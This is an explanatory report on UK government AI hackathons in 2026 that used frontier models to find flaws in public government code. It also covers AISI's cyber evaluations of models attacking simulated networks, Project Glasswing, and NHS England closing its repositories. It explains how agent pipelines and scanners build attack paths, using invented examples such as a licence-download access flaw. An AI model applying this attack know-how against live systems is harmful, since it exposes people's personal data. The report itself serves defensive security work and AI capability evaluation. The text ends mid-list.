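# The UK government's AI hackathons of 2026 and the 407 security findings in its own code

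## What the hackathons were and who ran them

In the spring of 2026, teams from nine UK government organisations met in person every week for about a month to look for security flaws in the government's own software. The meetings were hackathons, short events at which programmers work intensively together on one problem. The teams used frontier models, the most capable AI models available at the time, to search the government's public code repositories, which are online stores of source code that anyone can read. They produced 407 findings, or suspected weaknesses. Using the models cost £13,000, excluding staff time.

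Those figures come from *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a June 2026 case study by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3). GC3 also led the hackathons, so most public information about them comes from their organiser. GC3 did not name the nine organisations. Some may have been agencies rather than ministries, since the government uses "organisations" for both.

The hackathon teams used AI to look for flaws in ordinary government software, such as a website login that a stranger can skip. GC3 reported no weakness in any AI model. Short summaries often wrongly suggest that the government found 407 flaws in AI systems, which would be things like a chatbot that a stranger can trick into giving out private data. The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* can be read either way, though the article itself is clear. The AI Security Institute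 (AISI), which took part, also spends much of its time testing AI models, and this may add to the confusion.

### From a finding to a fix

Suppose a department runs a website where people renew their fishing licences. Its programmers keep the code in a repository, along with a record of every change. They run a scanner, a conventional program that checks code against fixed rules or lists of known flaws. The scanner they use is Gitleaks, which one of the hackathon teams also used. It looks for passwords and access keys that programmers have left in their code by mistake, and it flags a line that looks like the password to a database.

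At this point the programmers have a finding, which means a tool has flagged a possible weakness. It is a vulnerability if the password works and an outsider could use it to read the home addresses of people who fish, and a false positive if the password opens only a test database of invented names.

The headline number, 407, counts findings, and GC3 said that departments already understood some of them and had other safeguards in place. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the government had discovered and patched "hundreds of vulnerabilities", which is more than GC3 claimed. GC3 said that departments had fixed all the critical weaknesses and had patched the critical and high-risk issues that they judged an attacker could exploit, but it gave no total for the patches.

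An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as file search. On the licence site, an agent might open the login code, notice that it accepts a value from another file without checking it, open that file too, and continue until it finds a way round the login or has nothing left to try. AI companies charge for this by the token, a piece of text that averages a little less than an English word. A hundred lines of code might be a thousand tokens, so an agent that reads them five times will use about five thousand.

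Somebody then has to triage the findings, which means sorting them by whether they are real, how serious they are and what to fix first. If the licence site has forty findings, the team might throw out thirty, leave eight for the next routine update and send two to a programmer that afternoon. Severity ratings usually run from low through medium and high to critical. Most teams would call a flaw critical if it let any stranger run commands on the site's server, which is known as remote code execution. An error page that reveals a software version number would normally rate as low. Remediation is the repair itself. For the stray password, the department would issue a new one and disable the old one.

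GC3 used the words "critical" and "high-risk" without publishing its scale or the number of findings at each grade. Chapman (2026) pointed out in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* that this information was still missing in December for the combined 1,352 findings from the hackathons and a second, wider pilot.

### Reading code and attacking a system

There are two broad ways to look for flaws in software. One is to attack it while it runs. In a penetration test, the owner hires a specialist to try to break into the live system by sending it strange input, trying stolen passwords or looking for forgotten entry points. A successful break-in proves that the flaw is real. But the tester sees only what is visible from outside, and a clumsy test can knock a public service offline.

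The other way is to read the source code and work out what it would do, as the hackathon teams did. Intertek (2026), a testing company that wrote about the pilot in July, described it as purely defensive, with no simulated attacks on networks. That fits GC3's own account, which covers only the scanning of repositories. Someone reading the code can follow routes through a program that no outsider would find by chance, and can work on a copy without endangering the people using the service.

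Reading the code cannot establish how the live system is set up. The version in the repository may not be the one in service, a firewall may protect the faulty part, or a second check may catch whatever the first one misses. In one case during the hackathons, an agent lowered the rating of a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place. A search of this kind therefore tends to produce a long list of possible faults that people who know the live service have to work through.

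The government also had a central service that continually scans thousands of public bodies for roughly a thousand classes of weakness visible from the internet, and notifies whoever owns the system. *UK Government Shifts to Service-Led Cyber Governance After Audit* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Breandán Knowlton-Hung, deputy chief information security officer at the Civil Service, described the service at a London conference in September 2026. He said it helped cut the median time to fix flaws in internet domains from about 50 days to eight. This kind of scan is good at spotting a badly configured web address, but reading the code is a better way to find an error deep in a program's logic.

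Officials did not always distinguish between these activities when they talked about AI. At the start of June 2026, Paul Chichester of the National Cyber Security Centre told another London conference that frontier models were finding flaws inside government that would once have taken "weeks or months" to find. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats* (Witts, 2026) reports that he spoke of "pentesting and red teaming", both names for simulated attacks, so he may have been referring to more than the hackathons.

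### Who did what

GC3 convened the sessions, gave the teams access to the models, and let them choose their own methods and build their own tools. Each week GC3 noted which approaches had worked, and the teams built on the best of them in the next session.

The Cabinet Office created the centre in 2023 to coordinate cyber security across departments. By June 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) ran it in partnership. The NCSC, which the government formed in 2016 by merging four older organisations, is the UK's technical authority on cyber security. It advises departments and coordinates the response to most nationally significant attacks.

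Specialists from the NCSC and AISI worked closely with the teams, though GC3 did not say who did what. The hackathons gave AISI a chance to see how models performed on real government code. Its evaluations had shown models improving very quickly at cyber tasks, but only in artificial environments, and GC3 wrote that a high score there "does not necessarily translate" into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities.

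The departments' own staff did much of the rest. They built the search tools, checked the results and put the repairs through their usual procedures. They did this work because each department is responsible for the security of its own systems, and GC3's job is to coordinate.

On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it was breaking up DSIT. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, and the Government Digital Service moved to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). The announcement did not cover GC3, but DCMS appears to have taken on at least part of the work. It was one of the four bodies behind the October press release on extending the programme, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), and a DCMS spokesperson confirmed the results to the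 press in December.

### Why the government thought its systems were weak

Until April 2023, the government had no detailed, reliable data on how well its departments could withstand an attack, because departments graded themselves. It then introduced GovAssure, a scheme in which independent reviewers check the departments' answers. *Government cyber resilience* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes the first year's poor results. Thirty-five departments assessed 72 of their most critical IT systems, and reviewers checked 58 of those. The reviewers found that several basic controls were weak across departments, including asset management (knowing which systems you have) and protective monitoring (watching them for intruders). Officials told ministers that the risk was extremely high.

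GovAssure did not cover "legacy" systems, the ageing technology that departments still use but suppliers may no longer update. Departments reported at least 228 such systems in March 2024 and rated 63 red, meaning that serious problems were likely and would be damaging. They had no fully funded plan to fix 120 of the 228. Departments were also short of staff, and the National Audit Office found that one in three cyber security posts in central government was vacant or filled by temporary staff. Among the specialists who design secure systems, 70% were temporary.

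The UK government responded in January 2026 with its *Government Cyber Action Plan*. In it, ministers conceded that the cyber risk to the public sector was "critically high" and estimated that 28% of the government's technology was legacy. They also dropped a 2022 target for every government organisation to be resilient to known vulnerabilities and attack methods by 2030, saying it was no longer achievable.

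Most of the plan's requirements for departments concern accountability. Each department's most senior official, the accounting officer, is personally accountable for its cyber risk. That official must appoint a board member who understands cyber risk, a chief information security officer and a chief digital and information officer, and must ensure that the board hears regularly from both officers. Departments must also check their suppliers and oversee the public bodies they are responsible for. The Department of Health and Social Care, for instance, is accountable for cyber security across the health sector. A new Government Cyber Unit, which includes GC3, centrally manages risks too large for one department.

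The minister who launched the plan told Parliament that it had over £210 million in funding, and that government would have to meet requirements equivalent to those that a bill then before Parliament would set for essential services. The first phase, which is largely for setting up the new structures, runs until April 2027. Departments are to have costed improvement plans under way by April 2029.

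Eight months into the plan, Knowlton-Hung judged that assurance scores were rising each year, but too slowly for the threat. Knowlton-Hung's explanation was that the British government consists of about 465 separate bodies with their own leaders, budgets and systems, and an order from the centre achieves little where nobody has the time or money to carry it out. "A mandate is permission to direct," Knowlton-Hung told the conference, and it was better to offer departments something useful and let them take it up. The hackathons look like a small example of this approach, and GC3 presented them as a way of putting the Action Plan into practice.

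They reached only a small part of the problem, though, since nine organisations are about 2% of 465. Using public code narrowed the search further, but departments had already checked that code before release, so GC3 could let the companies behind the models see it with little further review. Few of the old systems that worried the National Audit Office are likely to have had public code. The teams were probably searching some of the government's better-maintained software, and they still found critical flaws.

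## April and May 2026: stronger models and the dispute over public code

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at exploiting software flaws that the company held it back from general release. AISI published its own tests of the model within a week. By the middle of May, about 50 organisations had access to Mythos to search for flaws in important software, and NHS England had begun to hide its source code because it feared what such models could do with it. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets standards for the government's online services, had told public bodies not to do this. GC3 ran its hackathons that spring, and in its account of them it cites Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the models that had changed the situation.

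### How AISI tested the models

AISI has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023, and has had to make the tests harder as the models improved. One kind of test is the capture-the-flag task, in which examiners hide a "flag", usually a short piece of text, in a system with a weakness. The model has to find the weakness and use it to reach the flag. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete tasks at that level.

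A capture-the-flag task tests one skill, while a real break-in can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

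Mythos failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against reading much into the failure because the model got stuck in the ordinary office IT rather than in the industrial part. Within weeks, AISI received a newer version of Mythos, which finished Cooling Tower in three out of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six out of ten. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos each finished The Last Ones in three out of ten.

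These were easy targets in some ways. The ranges had no staff watching for intruders and few of the defensive tools that a real company might run, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also gave the models network access at the start and told them to attack. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access, but could not say how the model would perform against well-defended ones. However, AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, when Mythos was still improving with extra tokens, so an attacker willing to pay for more might have got further.

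### How fast the models were improving

In May AISI published an estimate of the speed of progress. It measured the length of each of its shorter, self-contained tasks by the time a human expert would need. It then calculated each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, this was 16 minutes.

According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the time horizon of the best models (the length of task they can handle) doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. The previous November, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from a little less than threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the revised trend too, and AISI could not tell whether they were a single jump or the start of faster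 growth.

Part of the difficulty was that AISI was running out of hard tasks. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. When a model passes nearly every task, nobody can tell how long a task would have to be for it to start failing. The task lengths are also rough, because AISI had timed human experts on a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

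The trend before Mythos looks more reliable than the figures for any one model. AISI recalculated the trend leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data from METR, a research non-profit that measures AI performance on software engineering in a similar way, gave a doubling time of 4.2 months.

### Project Glasswing

AISI had tested the models on artificial systems. Evidence about real software came mostly from Anthropic, which had given Mythos to about 50 partners, including Cloudflare and Cisco, under a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair widely used software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the partners found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in one month. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them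 high or critical.

Anthropic did not say how many of the ten thousand a person had confirmed. It gave more detail on a separate search it ran itself, on more than 1,000 open-source projects (software whose code anyone may read and reuse). Mythos flagged 23,019 possible flaws there and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (about 91%) were real and 1,094 (62%) were as serious as Mythos had rated them. That is a good record for an automated search, although Anthropic did not explain how it chose which findings to check first.

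Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to slow down.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches odd. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project a fantastic public relations move, objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain in detail, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's explanation for the few patches was that people who find a flaw customarily give its maintainers about 90 days before publishing it, and most of that time remained. The custom also explains some of the secrecy, since details of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but it does not settle whether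 Mythos was unusual. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 performed close to Mythos's level. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, written after Anthropic released the successor Claude Mythos 5, records the sceptics' point that no catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5.

Government departments cared less about which company's model was ahead than whether any of them would help with their own code. Capture-the-flag tasks are designed to contain a weakness, and a model scores by breaking in. Ordinary code may not contain one, so a model searching it can waste a programmer's week on false positives, and even a true finding is useful only once somebody fixes the fault. GC3 set out to test whether the models would help despite these problems. Glasswing had provided some evidence that they would, but the figures came from the seller, and its partners included companies such as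 Cloudflare, whose business is security. GC3's test was harder because it involved nine public bodies in a government short of security staff.

### NHS England closes its code

Ministers' first public advice about Mythos was for companies. In *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the minister told a cyber security conference that he and the science secretary had written an open letter urging businesses to strengthen their defences. Public bodies had another worry because many of them publish their source code.

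They do so as a matter of policy. The Service Standard, which government digital teams have to meet, requires new code to be open and reusable unless there is a good reason to keep it closed. NHS England, which runs England's health service, has a similar standard. GDS had long ago listed the main exceptions. UKAuthority reported at the time that they were passwords and keys, the methods used to detect fraud, and anything that would reveal a policy before its announcement. Anna Shipman, then the open source lead at GDS, compared open code to a padlock, because you still need the key to open a padlock even though everyone knows how padlocks work.

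NHS England may have been losing enthusiasm for open source before Mythos existed. In December 2025 it took down the web pages that set out its open source policy, Digital Health News reported in *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages*. NHS England called this routine tidying, but a source who worked with the organisation blamed security concerns and a lack of capacity to maintain the code.

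On 29 April 2026 (the date given in Neowin's *Is this the end?*), NHS England sent staff a guidance note called SDLC-8. The note was internal, but journalists saw it, and Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) quotes its central rule: "all source code repositories must be private by default". The rule took effect on 11 May. A team could keep a repository public only if it declared an exceptional need by 6 May and the organisation's Engineering Board approved. NHS England said in the note that public repositories can reveal how a system works and is set up, and that AI models such as Mythos had become able to take in large amounts of code and reason about it. A spokesperson told Digital Health News that the restriction was temporary while the organisation assessed the impact of the new models, and that it would still publish code where there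 was a clear need.

No outsider seems to have had a firm count of the closures. Terence Eden, a former civil servant who had led open technology work at NHSX, the health service's former technology unit, put the number at nearly 200 repositories in mid-May. *Open by Default After AI*, a September paper by Kimmich and John (2026) for the Open Source Security Foundation, gives a range for 17 May of nearly 200 to over 850, depending on the source.

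The trigger for the decision is also uncertain. Kimmich and John write that NHS England acted after receiving reports of vulnerabilities through Project Glasswing. NHS England did not mention such reports in its statement to the press. Eden offers the same explanation only as a guess in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source* (2026), and he had filed a freedom of information request to find out. If NHS England did act on specific reports, its decision would be easier to understand, though an organisation that knows of specific flaws would normally start by repairing them.

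The closure quickly drew objections. An open letter of 1 May asking NHS England to keep its code open had 74 signatures when Digital Health News first reported on it and more than 2,000 two weeks later. On 4 May the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), a charity that campaigns for software anyone may use, study, share and improve, called on NHS England to reverse the closure. Saif Abed, who runs a cyber security advisory firm, supported it as a sensible temporary step, provided that the NHS then published an assessment of the threat and funded a plan to deal with it.

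### The arguments for closing code and for keeping it open

The argument for closing the code starts with how much work an attacker has to do. An outsider who cannot see the fishing licence website's code has to probe the site and guess how it works, while one who can see it might read that the login page never checks a certain value. Reading code used to be slow, skilled work, so few people would go through the thousands of files that a public body publishes. An AI model can go through them all, and do it again whenever they change.

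The hackathons are some of the best evidence for this view. The teams spent little on model usage and found critical flaws in code that anyone could download. A hostile group could have run a similar search of the same code, though without the departments' knowledge of how their live systems were set up. GC3 acknowledged in its case study that attackers can exploit the visibility that openness gives them.

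Closing public code might also give an organisation more time to fix flaws. Anthropic described the present as a risky interim in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. An organisation that knows it patches slowly could reasonably want to make its flaws harder to find until it has caught up.

The argument for openness is that hiding code does not remove its flaws. FSFE's *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) points out that attackers can still study the running service, its connections to other systems and the ready-made components in it. They can also bombard the service with malformed input until something breaks, a technique called fuzzing. AI helps with much of this too. Closing the code also shuts out people who might have reported a flaw and prevents other organisations from reusing it.

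Closing a repository also doesn't remove the copies other people have made. Eden and others had backed up every NHS repository by early May. A developer known as Jonty keeps a public list of repositories that UK government bodies have withdrawn, along with copies of the code. *The Code The British Government Doesn't Want You To See (Any More)* (List, 2026) reviews the collection and finds mostly website code, data analysis and odd bits of server software. The existence of copies weakens the case for hiding old code, since any serious attacker could find one. It is less of an objection to hiding new code, because old copies become a poorer guide to a live system as it changes.

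Eden also doubted that most of the NHS code was worth hiding, since much of it consisted of data sets, guidance, research tools and page designs that were of little use to an attacker. As an example of more sensitive code, he cited the Covid contact tracing app. Millions of people had the app on their phones and hostile states had good reason to study it, yet the government published its code and, by his account, this caused no security incident. That was before models could search code as Mythos does, so the example supports openness in general more than it addresses the worry about these models.

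Kimmich and John add that closing code because of one model makes little sense when others soon catch up. They cite AISI's July finding that the best models anyone could download were only four to seven months behind the leading ones at cyber tasks, and argue that an organisation cannot wait for the danger to pass. But the finding also supports the case for closing code, because many more attackers would soon have a capable model to use against public code.

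Both sides accept that source code helps an attacker, but they disagree about how much. GDS judged that the help was modest, though it might grow with AI, and that it mattered most where maintenance was weak and repairs were slow. It attributed its view of the main risks to "user research" and gave no figures. NHS England published no assessment. Neither body reported having the same model attack the same service with and without the source code, which would be one way to measure how much the code helps.

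### The guidance of 14 May

GDS issued its guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, three days after the NHS England deadline. The guidance mentioned recent reports of organisations restricting access to their repositories, and how quickly leaders "may reach for blanket closure", without naming NHS England. Eden called the guidance brutal by civil service standards.

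GDS told public bodies to keep code open by default and to focus on faster repairs. Anyone who wants an exception has to write a short threat model that identifies the attacker, what the attacker would gain from publication, and how that could realistically lead to harm. The exception should cover as little code as possible and expire unless somebody renews it.

Suppose the fishing licence site offers a discount to disabled anglers and has some code that flags suspicious claims. If the team published that code, an attacker who wanted a cheap licence could see which answers raise suspicion and word a false claim to avoid them. The team could probably keep that code closed, but it would have no grounds for closing the code that draws the site's buttons. "AI might find something" would not be sufficient grounds either, because it identifies no particular attacker or path to harm.

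A team may ask for an exception only once its system meets a minimum standard:

- a named owner and a plan for maintenance
- a contact for people who want to report a vulnerability, and a process for triage
- no passwords, keys or sensitive operational details in the code, and controls to keep them out
- a secure design, with evidence for it
- automatic scanning for vulnerabilities, secrets and outdated components
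- agreed deadlines for patching critical and high-severity flaws
- a clear label on any code that nobody maintains, and an owner for any service still running on it

GDS did not want departments to make code private instead of maintaining it, and it wrote that anyone whose system was too neglected to run safely should repair or retire it. It also worried that staff might feel safer after closing their code and put off repairs. The private code could become less fit to publish, so that reopening it would take more work with each month, and other departments could copy the excuse.

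This advice is sound for a well-staffed team, but harder to follow for teams running the legacy systems that worried the National Audit Office. A hospital cannot switch off its appointment system just because the programmers have left. GDS recommended that such teams draw on shared staff, but the guidance came with no money for this. Hiding the code of such a service for a few months might be slightly better than doing nothing, but GDS's rules do not allow it.

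### What NHS England did next

Six months later, NHS England showed no sign of reversing course, according to Näder (2026) in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, an FSFE article of 23 November. At least 152 more repositories had disappeared from their public addresses across four NHS-related organisations since the start of September, and about a third of those organisations' repositories had gone since May. The missing repositories included code for GP services, vaccination, screening and the analysis behind official health statistics.

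FSFE is a campaigning organisation and took the September figure from Jonty's list, which records only that a repository is no longer where it used to be, so a few may have moved. Still, the trend is clear enough, and a measure described as temporary in May was still growing in November. By these figures, about two thirds of the repositories were still public half a year after the deadline for making nearly all of them private. Either the Engineering Board approved a great many exceptions or staff were slow to carry out the order.

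Other parts of government kept publishing their code. In September the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government published the code of the system that manages data for Homes for Ukraine, a scheme that finds British hosts for refugees. In *Moving Share Homes for Ukraine data's code to open source*, Stevens (2026) gave the usual reason, that other organisations could reuse the software instead of paying to build it again, and accepted that some code must stay private for security.

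So two public bodies could read the same standard and do opposite things. Kimmich and John trace this to a gap in enforcement. GDS sets standards for the whole of government but enforces them inconsistently, and NHS England has considerable independence from central government. NHS England already had open source policies, but set them aside as soon as managers became alarmed. Kimmich and John think better wording would not have helped, because no authority had both the standing and the will to insist. Eden suggested giving GDS the power to veto such decisions. That would be a considerable change from the approach Knowlton-Hung described, of offering departments help and letting them choose whether to take it.

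Kimmich and John are also wary of enforcement by paperwork. They describe how the US government required its software suppliers to sign statements that they followed secure development practices, then dropped the requirement in January 2026 as burdensome and unproven. The technical framework behind the statements survived. Kimmich and John prefer evidence that a machine can check. A simple program could check parts of the GDS minimum standard, such as whether a repository has a named owner and a contact for security reports, but it would be harder to automate a check of whether the design is secure.

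### Why the first pilot used public code

The same openness that alarmed NHS England made the hackathons easy to start. A department generally has to send code to the company that runs a frontier model in order to search it with that model. Before sending private code, the department should make sure that it contains no passwords, personal data or hints of unannounced policy, and agree with the company on what happens to it afterwards. Public code needed very little of this, because departments had checked it before release and the model companies could already download it.

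That earlier examination was not perfect. *Researchers 'god-tier' flaws and leaked credentials in UK government's open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) reports that in November the security company ControlPlane found leaked credentials in the government's public code. But a password in a public repository is already exposed, and sending it to one more reader adds little harm. Public code was also the obvious place for an attacker with a similar model to begin, so the departments had a reason to search it first. GC3 left closed code for the second pilot.

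## How the teams searched the code

The simplest way to search code with AI is to give an agent the repository and ask it to report any security flaws. AISI's engineers tried this on their own research platform, in an exercise separate from the hackathons. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the search was easy to set up and produced more reports of high and critical flaws than the other two methods tested. But an experienced engineer who knew the code found that many of the flaws were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit in practice. Sorting the reports took so long that this method used the most staff time of the three.

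The hackathon teams built more elaborate methods, apparently to avoid this problem. GC3 briefly describes three of them in its case study. One team passed each repository through a series of AI agents that checked one another's work. Another ran conventional scanners and gave the results to a model. A third wrote reusable instructions for Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. GC3 did not say how many of the 407 findings came from each method, so we can't tell which worked best. Nine organisations took part, and the other teams may have worked differently.

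### The six-stage pipeline

One team built a pipeline that ran every public repository through six stages in a fixed order: triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. GC3 called this an adversarial chain because each stage "reads and challenges the last".

A model asked to find flaws will often report some even if the code has none, which is the reason for the challenges. A second agent told to dispute the first one's claim may notice that the first agent misread the code.

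GC3 did not explain what each of the six agents did, but their names allow a reasonable guess. Take an invented flaw in the fishing licence website. Anglers can download a copy of their licence from a web address that ends in the licence number, such as 48213. An angler who changes the number to 48214 gets a stranger's licence, with the stranger's name and home address. The pipeline might handle the flaw like this:

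1. Triage: an agent goes through the repository to decide what deserves attention. It passes over the page designs and picks out the download code, which handles personal data and accepts a number from the user. It reports that the code may release licences to the wrong people.
2. Validator: another agent reads the download code to see whether the claim is true. It confirms that the code fetches whichever licence matches the number, without comparing the licence's owner with the person who has logged in.
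3. Auditor: this agent looks for reasons why the validator might be wrong. It finds a separate file that checks ownership before any page in the "my account" area opens, and the download page is in that area. The finding now looks like a false positive.
4. Tracer: this agent follows a request from the moment it reaches the site to the moment the licence goes out. It discovers two routes to the download code. One passes through the ownership check, but the other, which programmers wrote for an old phone app, does not. The finding looks real again.
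5. Judge: this agent weighs the arguments and sets a severity. An attacker would need an account, which lowers the rating, but licence numbers run in sequence, so the attacker could collect every angler's address by counting upwards. The judge rates the flaw high.
6. Summary: the last agent writes a short report that gives the files involved, the unprotected route and a suggested repair.

The real stages may have divided the work differently. Triage usually means sorting findings that already exist, so the first agent may have started with a quick list of suspected flaws and ranked them. The validator and the auditor are especially hard to tell apart by name.

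According to GC3, the agents worked through the pipeline by themselves, but the team escalated findings by hand. A team member "checked every line", verified again that the weakness was exposed, and dealt with the false positives. "Every line" probably means every line of the agents' results, since a person who read all the code would have little need for the agents. In the invented case, this person would find out whether the old phone app's route still works. The department may have blocked it at the firewall years ago, which no agent could learn from the repository.

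This pipeline produced the real finding that an agent downgraded because of a backup mechanism. GC3 did not say what the mechanism was or which stage discovered it. It may have resembled the ownership check in the invented case, a safeguard in one file that makes up for a gap in another. When AISI gave a model its source code, the model reported some weaknesses that had a remedy elsewhere in the code because it had not cross-checked. An agent whose job is to challenge a finding has more reason to look for such remedies.

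It can also lead the pipeline to reject a real flaw. If the invented search had ended with the auditor, the agents would have dismissed a leak of every angler's address, and anyone who read only the surviving findings would never have learned of the leak. GC3 did not say whether anyone rechecked the findings that the agents had downgraded or rejected. Reading a random sample of them would be an easy way to estimate how often the agents were wrong.

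### Why several checks help, and when they don't

A hypothetical example shows why a team would use so many stages. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidate findings, of which 50 are real, and a check keeps 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. One check leaves 45 real findings and 95 false ones. A second check that is equally good and makes its mistakes independently leaves about 40 real findings and 10 false ones.

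| | Real findings | False findings | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| After one check | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| After two checks | about 40 | about 10 | 81% |
| After three checks | about 36 | about 1 | 97% |

The check keeps real findings at nine times the rate of false ones, so each round multiplies the ratio of real to false findings by nine. The ratio starts at 1 to 19, rises to 9 to 19 after one check and reaches 81 to 19 after two. If a programmer needs an hour to examine each finding, the original list would take about 27 working weeks, and the list after two checks would take seven or eight days.

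But two checks also discard about ten of the 50 real flaws, and a third discards four more. Five checks of this kind would leave only 30. So a long pipeline should not have a strict filter at every stage, and some of the hackathon team's stages, such as the summary, presumably rejected nothing.

A team that worries more about missing a flaw than about wasting time can use less strict checks. If each check kept 98% of the real findings and 30% of the false ones, two checks would leave 48 real findings and about 86 false ones. The programmer would have 134 findings to read instead of 50, but the search would lose only two real flaws. For a service that holds medical records, the extra two weeks or so of work could easily be worth it.

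All these figures depend on the two checks being independent, meaning that a false finding that passes the first check is no more likely than any other false finding to pass the second. That is unlikely when the same model does both checks. Suppose the licence site uses a ready-made component that blocks a certain attack by default, and the model lacks this information. The model reports a flaw, and when it checks the report, it still lacks the information and so confirms the flaw.

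The second check might then keep 60% of the 95 remaining false findings instead of 10%. It would probably also keep nearly all the real flaws that passed the first check, say 44 of the 45. That leaves 44 real findings and 57 false ones, so more than half the list is still wrong, compared with about a fifth if the checks were independent. The team loses fewer real flaws this way, but has many more false findings left to sort out. If the model always repeated its first verdict, the second check would remove nothing, and the team would still have to pay for the extra tokens.

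Agents may also share mistakes because they read one another's work. If the validator argues confidently and well for a flaw that does not exist, the auditor may believe it. Telling the auditor to attack the argument should help, though it may then also object to true claims. A team could hide the validator's conclusion from the auditor and compare their answers afterwards. The hackathon team instead had each stage read the previous stage's work.

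The tracer in the invented case was useful because it looked at evidence that the earlier agents had not seen. Giving each stage different files or a different question can make the stages less likely to share mistakes, even if they all use the same model. Using a different model for some stages may also help, although models trained on much of the same public code will miss some of the same problems. GC3 did not say whether the team used one model throughout.

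A person who knows the live service has information that an agent can't get from the code. In its own exercise, AISI passed some of the reports through a second model, and its engineers then compared the findings with the code and the live system. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that the NCSC, in guidance on finding vulnerabilities with AI, similarly advised organisations to verify results through both AI and human review.

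GC3 did not publish how many candidates entered the pipeline or how many each stage rejected, so the calculation can't use real numbers from the hackathons, and nobody outside the team can work out how good the checks were.

### Scanners first, then a model

Another team started with conventional scanners. GC3 described these as deterministic, which means that the same scanner with the same rules gives the same results every time it reads the same code. A model may report a flaw on Monday and miss it on Tuesday. The team's scanners included four free tools, each of which looks for different things:

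- Gitleaks looks for stray passwords and keys, including in the record of past changes, where a password remains readable after a programmer has deleted it from the current version.
- Trivy lists the ready-made components that a project uses and compares their versions with databases of known vulnerabilities. It also checks configuration files for unsafe settings.
- Semgrep compares code with patterns that describe risky programming. One pattern might match any database command that a program builds out of text typed by a user, because an attacker could type a command of their own.
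- Hadolint checks Dockerfiles. A Dockerfile is a list of instructions for building a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Hadolint warns, for example, if the instructions leave the program running with an administrator's powers.

Scanners like these are quick, cost almost nothing to run and cover every file. But Gitleaks cannot check whether a password still works, and Trivy may flag a faulty component that the program never uses in a dangerous way. The team combined the results in a ranked document and gave it to a model, which worked in three stages.

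In the first stage, which GC3 called discovery, the model used the scanners' results as leads and read the source code itself, comparing it with "OWASP and CWE frameworks". OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes security guidance for programmers. It is best known for its Top Ten, a list of the most serious kinds of risk in web applications. The first risk on the list is broken access control, which lets people see or do things they should not. GC3 did not say which of OWASP's lists the team used.

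CWE stands for Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of more than 900 types of weakness in software and hardware. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains it and gives each type a number. The invented flaw in the licence downloads would come under CWE-639, which covers programs that let a user access someone else's record by changing an identifying number.

The similarly named CVE list, which MITRE also runs, records individual vulnerabilities in particular products. It grows much faster than CWE, with more than 40,000 entries for 2025 according to Digital Watch. Trivy relies mainly on records of this kind. It can detect that a department is using a component with a known vulnerability, but the department's own code will rarely have an entry. CWE is more useful for that code because it describes the kinds of mistake that any programmer might make.

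These lists give the model a checklist. Without one, it may write at length about the first suspicious thing it finds and fail to check whether the login page limits attempts. The lists also supply common names for flaws, which makes it easier to notice when two agents have reported the same one in different words.

Next came the chain investigation, in which the model tried to combine single findings into attack paths. An attack path is a series of steps, each of which makes the next one possible. The scanners might produce these three results for the fishing licence site, again an invented case:

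- Gitleaks finds the password to the database of licence holders. On its own this is a modest problem, because the database accepts connections only from the site's own servers.
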